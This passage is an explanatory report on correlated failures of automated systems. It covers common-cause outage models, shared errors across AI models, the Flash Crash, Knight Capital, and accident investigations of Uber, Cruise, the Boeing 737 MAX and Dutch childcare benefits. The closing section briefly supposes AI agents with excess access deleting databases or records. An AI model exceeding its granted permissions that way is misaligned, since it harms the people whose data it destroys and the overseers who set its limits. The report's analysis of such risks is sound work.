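Most real cases fall between these extremes. The hospitals might use different models that run in the same data centre, or the same model with different local software. Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to deal with this problem in backup equipment. Let q be the failure probability of each system. A fraction β of it comes from common causes, which make all n systems fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each system separately. Then:

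P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

For 100 hospitals, the last term is negligible. If β is 10%, all the hospitals fail together on 0.1% of days, or about once in three years. If β is 1%, they all fail together about once in 27 years. Better local software would hardly change these figures, because it doesn't remove the common causes.

The same formula shows how much a backup helps. If a hospital runs two models and needs only one of them to work, both will fail on one day in 10,000 when their failures are independent, but on about one day in 900 when β is 10%.

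Estimating β is difficult because joint failures are rare. Engineers often rely on records of similar equipment, but new AI models have few such records. The β model also assumes that a common cause disables every system or none, whereas many causes disable only some. If three independent suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 of the hospitals, the daily chance that all 100 fail falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance that at least 20 fail rises from 1% to about 3%. Adding suppliers therefore makes total failure much rarer and partial failure more common, which is worthwhile if the region can cope with the loss of 50 hospitals but not 100.

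### The outages of September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times and explanations below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

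| Service | Disruption, Pacific Time | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | From 6:30 a.m., for about three and a half hours | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| Claude | From about 6:30 to 9:16 a.m. | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | From about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error, for the first period |

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, also apologised to its "compute partners" but did not name them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was plausibly one of them. It had leased all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has over 220,000 processors, according to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware). But Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude, and Xinhua reported the next day that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

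The timing and the lease make a shared cause more likely for Grok and Claude than for ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed over an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different explanation for its outage. On the day of the outages, the Greek news site Insider.gr suggested a fault in shared cloud services or internet routing, but the companies' later statements did not support this. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* does not settle whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a dependency that outsiders can't see.

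The evidence that the failures spread to a customer is stronger. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its problems on those of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Having several suppliers did not protect it when two of them failed at the same time. If the Memphis outage did cause Claude's problems, a business that kept Claude as a backup for Grok would have had no backup that morning, even though competing companies supply the two models.

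These outages caused no known deaths or serious injuries. An outage is also easy to notice, so users can switch to another procedure. When many systems give the same wrong answer, the failure is harder to notice because they all appear to be working.

### Different models with the same errors

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the risk that every system a person deals with will fail them. Their main example is hiring, where a few suppliers dominate the market for software that screens applicants. One of them, HireVue, had 700 corporate customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. If the software misjudges an applicant, all of these companies could reject that person.

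They measured this with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 1 when systems fail independently. In one of the paper's examples, two models each misclassify two people out of four. If they misclassify the same two, both models fail half of the people. The expected share under independence is a quarter (0.5 × 0.5), so H is 2. For two hospitals that share a triage model with a 1% error rate, H would be 0.01/0.0001, or 100.

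Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises H. They used American census data to train models for three tasks, such as predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on records of different people from the same population. They ran similar tests on German credit records. Accuracy was almost the same either way, but the models that shared their data generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, partly because so few people were failed by every model that the results could fluctuate by chance. For racial groups, H stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the effect.

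Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models adapted from one foundation model shared fewer errors than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the one set of photographs they were trained on. Among the adapted models, errors overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained all of it.

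*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that systems already in use also tend to fail on the same cases, and that improving the models mostly did not reduce this overlap. In dermatology, human dermatologists' errors partly predicted the models' errors. Some of the overlap therefore comes from cases that are hard for both people and models, and a wider choice of suppliers would not remove it.

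*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of errors across language models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
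| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |

When one model checks another, a person can review the cases where they disagree, but the check misses an error if both models give the same wrong answer. On HELM, that would happen in 60% of the cases where both models were wrong.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often. A hospital that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

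Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The agreement was also measured on quiz questions, which are very different from triage.

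Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 language models and real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error.

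A shared model had benefits in a second simulation, in which each firm hired one person and applicants could choose between offers. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers. Applying to many firms also gave less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

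Correlated errors also reduce the value of asking several models for an opinion. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is worth only this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that run on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A simulated betting market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

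Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared failures. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But these correlations overstate how alike the models are, because even two perfect forecasters who both gave a coin a 50% chance of landing heads would always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training, which would affect the correlations.

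### When everyone uses the better algorithm

The usual worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, is that an unexpected shock will make them all fail together. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can also make decisions worse on average even without a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can get its ranking from its own human evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

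Let U_A and U_H be the expected quality of the first hire when that firm uses the algorithm or humans. Let U_AH be the expected quality of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used humans, and so on for the other combinations. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains nothing by switching between methods: U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.
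2. A less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, so U_HH > U_AH.
3. Therefore U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_HH. The two firms together hire worse people when both use the algorithm than when both use humans.

If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it whatever the other does, yet both still end up worse off than with independent rankings. This is because the firm that chooses second no longer gets a second opinion when both use the same list.

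The result depends on the type of ranking error. It always holds in one standard model of these errors, but in another, sharing a list makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates, sharing is better. The losses from sharing can also be small. Hires were about 4% worse in one example with three candidates, and average quality fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

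For catastrophic failures, the greater danger is a shock that hits many systems at once, which Kleinberg and Raghavan set aside. But their result undermines a common defence of monoculture, that a better algorithm at least improves ordinary decisions.

### The Flash Crash

Systems that share no parts can still fail together if each reacts to what the others do. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9%. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September.

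According to the regulators, a large investor started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

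This trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. A simplified model shows why that is dangerous. Let B be the normal volume per minute and m the number of trades that each contract sold by the program sets off. The volume in minute t is then:

V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

If m is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. If m is above about 11, the volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell or something stops it.

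The fall spread from futures to shares because traders buy in one market and sell in the other whenever prices diverge. Many automated systems then stopped trading, as they were designed to do when prices moved so sharply, and this removed most of the remaining buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Futures prices began to recover after a five-second trading halt.

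The selling program and the systems that shut down all worked as designed, so testing each of them separately would probably not have revealed the problem. But the explanation remains disputed. Some researchers and the futures exchange thought the regulators gave too much weight to the one large seller, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

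### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's $460 million loss on 1 August 2012 also came from automated trading, but from a fault within a single firm. According to an SEC order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function unused since 2003. On the missed server, the setting switched that function back on.

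The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was complete. It never stopped, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the function. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then suspected the new code and tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, turning a fault on one server into a common-cause failure of all eight.

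The programs at the centre of Knight's loss and the Flash Crash followed rules that people had written, and neither event depended on machine learning. Both are relevant here because the systems acted fast and affected each other, which could also happen with learned models.

The Knight failure and the Flash Crash differ in how far they spread. Knight's trades moved some prices sharply, including those of 37 stocks that changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But other firms' systems kept working, and most of the loss fell on Knight, which needed a $400 million rescue. Better checks at Knight could have prevented the failure, whereas no single firm could have seen the whole problem in the Flash Crash or fixed it.

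### Normal accidents and their critics

Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will inevitably have accidents. His normal accident theory is one explanation for events like the Flash Crash. Perrow distinguished an ordinary component failure from a "normal accident", in which several failures interact in ways that the operators can't understand at the time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion.

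In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to intervene. Perrow argued that no organisation can manage both complexity and tight coupling well. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, central control simplifies a system but couples its parts more tightly, while giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but adds complexity.

Knight's loss only partly fits the theory. It began with a simple component failure, a missed installation. But the staff could not understand what they were seeing, and they had little time to work it out because Knight was losing about $10 million a minute.

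Perrow's critics studied organisations with long safety records, including air traffic control, nuclear power stations and American aircraft carriers. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" escape his dilemma by setting goals centrally and making decisions locally. Everyone trains for the same priorities, often in simulations, so the people closest to a problem can act without waiting for orders. The organisations also have backups, put safety ahead of other aims, and learn by trial and error only within narrow limits.

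The dispute is hard to settle with evidence, because Perrow's supporters can say that a system that has run for 30 years without an accident will still have one, and admirers of a high-reliability organisation can say after an accident that it had stopped behaving like one. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to compare the theories in 1993 by examining near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow.

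Williams and Yampolskiy describe how high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory could both be right. Staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong, a process called practical drift. The parts of the organisation then work more and more independently, so they are no longer prepared when an emergency forces them to act closely together again. On this view, high-reliability practices slow the drift, and Perrow's theory describes what happens when those practices fail.

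The practices of high-reliability organisations depend on skilled people who have time to act. An air traffic controller may have minutes to separate two aircraft. In the Flash Crash, traders' computers exchanged thousands of contracts in seconds, too fast for even the best-trained staff to intervene in each trade. Normal accident theory therefore seems the better guide to automated markets, unless their designers slow them down.

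### Financial regulators on AI

Banks and investment funds use far more machine learning than they did in 2012, and regulators worry about firms making similar decisions and relying on the same suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions, act alike in a crisis and amplify the shock. It also warned that a weakness in widely used models could make many lenders misjudge the same risk at once.

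The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that official monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage. The board focused particularly on firms' dependence on a few suppliers of AI models, chips and cloud computing. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

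These are mostly warnings about what could happen. Traders also have a strong reason to use different strategies, because a strategy loses much of its profit once everybody uses it. That reason is weaker in lending or fraud detection, where a bank gains little from a model that gives different results from its competitors' models, and it doesn't stop firms from sharing data centres. Regulators would need to know which firms rely on the same models and suppliers before they could estimate anything like β for the financial system.

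## Accidents in vehicles, aircraft and public administration

When an automated system kills somebody or ruins a family's finances, official investigators usually find a chain of causes, though people often say only that "the AI failed". Investigators ask what the system sensed or computed, what it did next, which safeguard should have caught the error, and why that safeguard didn't work.

Four cases are documented well enough to follow the chain in this way. One, the Boeing 737 MAX, involved conventional automation without machine learning. It is relevant because Boeing relied on pilots to correct the automation, much as AI developers often rely on a human supervisor.

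### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, and an operator was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

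| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
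| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road, which would have been enough to predict a collision even without classifying her correctly.

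The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

When the system finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. It calculated that it couldn't, so it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and began to slow gently. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

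A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the braking limits mattered more than the delay. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from her. Uber let the braking force build up only gradually, so immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 32 and 35 mph. With the full braking force that the road allowed, about 9 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

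19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Real brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake could have done this. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory brake on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy.

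The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Other contributing causes included the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

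Uber's earlier accidents gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Hill (2024) reports in *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* that the taxi then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

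The dragging was a separate event from the first impact. Luu stresses in notes on the investigation that the taxi hit the woman, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise and General Motors had the engineering consultancy Exponent investigate the technical cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Fortune (2024) reports that the system classified the event as a side collision and began to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

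Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is safe only if the system has assessed the first crash correctly. Cruise's fallback relied on the same perception system that had just failed, so a manoeuvre designed to reduce danger caused some of the harm.

Nobody was in the taxi to stop it. Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but according to Fortune, investigators could not establish exactly what they saw that evening. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and not have driven on without checking.

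Road testing was unlikely to reveal this failure. In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was 5% to 39%.

The company's account of the accident was also incomplete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not mentioned the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise's other taxis stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash, and the regulator was judging their safety without knowing about the dragging.

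Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the firm found poor leadership and mistakes in judgement but no intentional deceit. By its account, Cruise's staff had meant to show officials a video of the crash instead of describing it, and a bad internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the crucial part.

There are reasons to treat that finding with caution. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then its chief executive had resigned and it had dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise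 "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

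The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to lower the nose. According to the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), Boeing also wanted the aircraft to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

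The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Mechanics had fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it with switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. The pilots did not fully counter the final activations, and the force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

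Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but rated this hazard as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the resulting movement, respond within about three seconds and reverse it. Boeing's simulator tests supported the rating only because they left out much of what a real sensor failure would do. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the testers moved the tail but did not simulate the other effects of a false sensor reading, which also makes the control column shake, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

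Boeing also raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 but never simulated the larger movement. The tail can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its range. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

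The "major" rating rested on an optimistic assumption about pilots, and it meant that Boeing did not have to do a more detailed failure analysis, which is generally mandatory only for hazards rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That analysis was the work most likely to show that the rating was wrong, because it could have exposed the design's dependence on one sensor.

KNKT made a simple estimate of how much the rating mattered. About 250 aircraft had flown some 500,000 hours in total, which gave their sensors a million hours of use, and one sensor had failed. One failure in a million hours is acceptable for a hazard rated "major", where the limit is about one in 100,000, but not for one rated "hazardous", where the limit is one in 10 million.

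A rate based on one failure is very uncertain. KNKT also reports a longer record for the 737, with 25 false stall warnings, mostly from sensor failures, in over 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, which is roughly the limit for a hazardous failure but about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Whatever the rate, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure.

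Other safeguards failed too. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had discovered the error and left it for a later update. It had also proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed, so the pilots did not know the system existed.

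The same aircraft had survived the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off the electric control of the tail after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, then flew on to Jakarta. The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning or the runaway tail. The engineers cleaned and tested the wrong parts, and the aircraft took off again with the faulty sensor. A more complete report might have prevented the crash.

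AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) summarises KNKT's nine findings as a chain of faulty design, weak pilot performance and maintenance lapses. The Ethiopian crash suggests that fixing the pilot and maintenance problems would not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a false MCAS activation. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they turned the electric control back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

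### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal unfolded over years, unlike a crash. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents who had made small mistakes or none. A parliamentary committee examined the affair in 2020 and called its report *Unprecedented Injustice*.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier applications to score each application's risk of containing errors. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

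Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no explanation of why the model had rated an application as risky. Without a reason, they could not easily recognize a bad score, although their review was in principle a safeguard against one.

Biased selection can also produce data that seems to justify it. Suppose that Dutch and foreign applicants make mistakes equally often, but officials check five times the share of foreign applicants. They will find five times as many mistakes per foreign applicant as per Dutch applicant. If the training data then counts every unchecked application as correct, the next version of the model will rate foreign applicants as riskier.

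The tax authority's reading of the law, not the model, determined how much a parent had to repay. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit for the year. A parent who received €12,000 and could not account for a payment of €200 might have to repay all €12,000. Officials could also accuse parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

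The authority also suspected many parents without using the model. A fraud team set up in 2013, after an outcry over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without evidence against each family.

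The later safeguards were legal and political. An adviser inside the tax authority warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. The parliamentary committee also blamed ministers and parliament, which had passed a harsh law with little room for individual circumstances.

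The model affected which parents were likely to be checked, while the law and its interpretation made the result of a check ruinous. The scandal would probably still have happened without the model, though perhaps with fewer foreign victims. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, a discriminatory model would still have been unlawful, but most of the parents it selected would have owed small sums.

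### Whether "the AI failed"

| | First error | Harmful action | Main human safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | System lost track of the pedestrian's movement | Car did not brake hard | Operator | She was watching a television show |
| San Francisco | System misread the collision | Car pulled over with a woman underneath | Remote staff | What they saw is unclear |
| 737 MAX | Sensor gave a false angle | Software kept pushing the nose down | Pilots | They faced many alerts and an unfamiliar or hard-to-correct fault |
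| Dutch benefits | Authority treated parents as suspects on weak grounds | Authority demanded full repayment | Officials and courts | They applied an all-or-nothing rule |

We can test the claim by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one factor had been different. In Tempe, better tracking, the car's factory-installed emergency braking or an attentive operator would probably have saved the woman. The AI's failure explains only why the car needed a safeguard, and Uber had weakened or removed several.

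The claim fits the San Francisco crash better, because the perception system misinterpreted the collision and no operator was in the car to overrule it. But engineers had chosen a fallback that could move the car after such an error. The organisation's best-documented failure, its incomplete disclosure, came after the injury and can't have caused it.

The 737 MAX software worked as specified, given the sensor reading it received. The fault was in the specification and in the assessment that approved it. The claim is weakest for the Dutch case, in which people's decisions caused most of the harm and could have done so with a paper filing system.

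The evidence from the Tempe and Lion Air crashes supports the common view that component, operator and organisation fail together. This view fits the other cases less exactly, because the Cruise car had no operator on board and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots apparently followed at least part of the procedure they had been given.

The failures in each accident were linked. The false sensor reading on the Lion Air aircraft both activated MCAS and set off the alerts that confused the pilots. In Tempe, the same company limited the software's braking, switched off the car's factory-installed automatic braking and removed the second operator. Multiplying the failure probabilities of these safeguards would have made both systems look far safer than they were, because that calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently. The same error arises with backup equipment that shares a common cause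 of failure.

Organisational causes need careful treatment because they are easy to find in hindsight. Many young companies have no safety division, and most of them have not caused a death. Uber's lack of one is therefore weaker evidence of what caused the fatal crash than its decision to switch off an automatic braking system that stopped the car or slowed it sharply in later tests.

Legal blame for an accident does not always match its causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, because she could have put her phone away.

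### People as the last safeguard

Human supervisors failed for different reasons in these cases. The Tempe operator had too little to do. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. If hazards arise at random, an operator who looks down 34% of the time will miss the start of about a third of them.

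Research that the NTSB cites also found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Making an automated system more reliable can therefore make its operator less effective. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and its operator misses 10% of these errors, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the operator then misses half of its errors, one gets through every 20,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in reliability has only halved the rate of missed errors.

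The 737 pilots, by contrast, had too much to do. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds of the first activation, about as fast as Boeing had assumed. Finding the cause of the force was much harder than reacting to it. The crew that succeeded had an extra pilot in the cockpit and still took more than three and a half minutes to identify the remedy, over 70 times Boeing's three-second assumption.

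Dutch officials had more time than any pilot, but they lacked an explanation of the score and a rule allowing proportionate repayment. In San Francisco, a remote assistant would have needed a clear view of the woman and enough time to intervene before the car moved. A supervisor is therefore a safeguard only if they are paying attention, can tell what is wrong, and have the time and authority to correct it.

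Human supervision can still prevent accidents. The first Lion Air crew saved their aircraft. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and no earlier encounter had ended in a death.

### How far four cases can go

Because of those successes, we can't use these cases to estimate how often each cause occurs. When a supervisor catches an error, there is usually no accident and no official report. Every serious accident in a supervised system therefore involves a supervisor who failed to prevent it, so counting accidents would suggest that supervisors catch no errors, even if they catch 99% of them.

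The cases are also unusual because they led to long investigations, which tend to uncover organisational problems that would not appear in a short police report. Determining whether perception errors or inattentive operators cause more harm would require records of many ordinary crashes and near misses, along with the number of miles or decisions without a problem.

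## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can take a far wider range of actions than Uber's test car, which could steer, accelerate and brake, or Boeing's flight-control software, which could move one part of the tail. With access to a company's command line, an agent can write files, install software, send emails, spend money and delete records. The commands it might type are too numerous to list, unlike the movements of a car.

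### What changes when a model can act

An AI agent can delete a database itself, whereas a chatbot that recommends deleting one does no harm unless somebody follows the advice. The agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do. An agent with access only to a test database can't destroy customer records, however badly it errs, but companies often give agents more access than the task requires.

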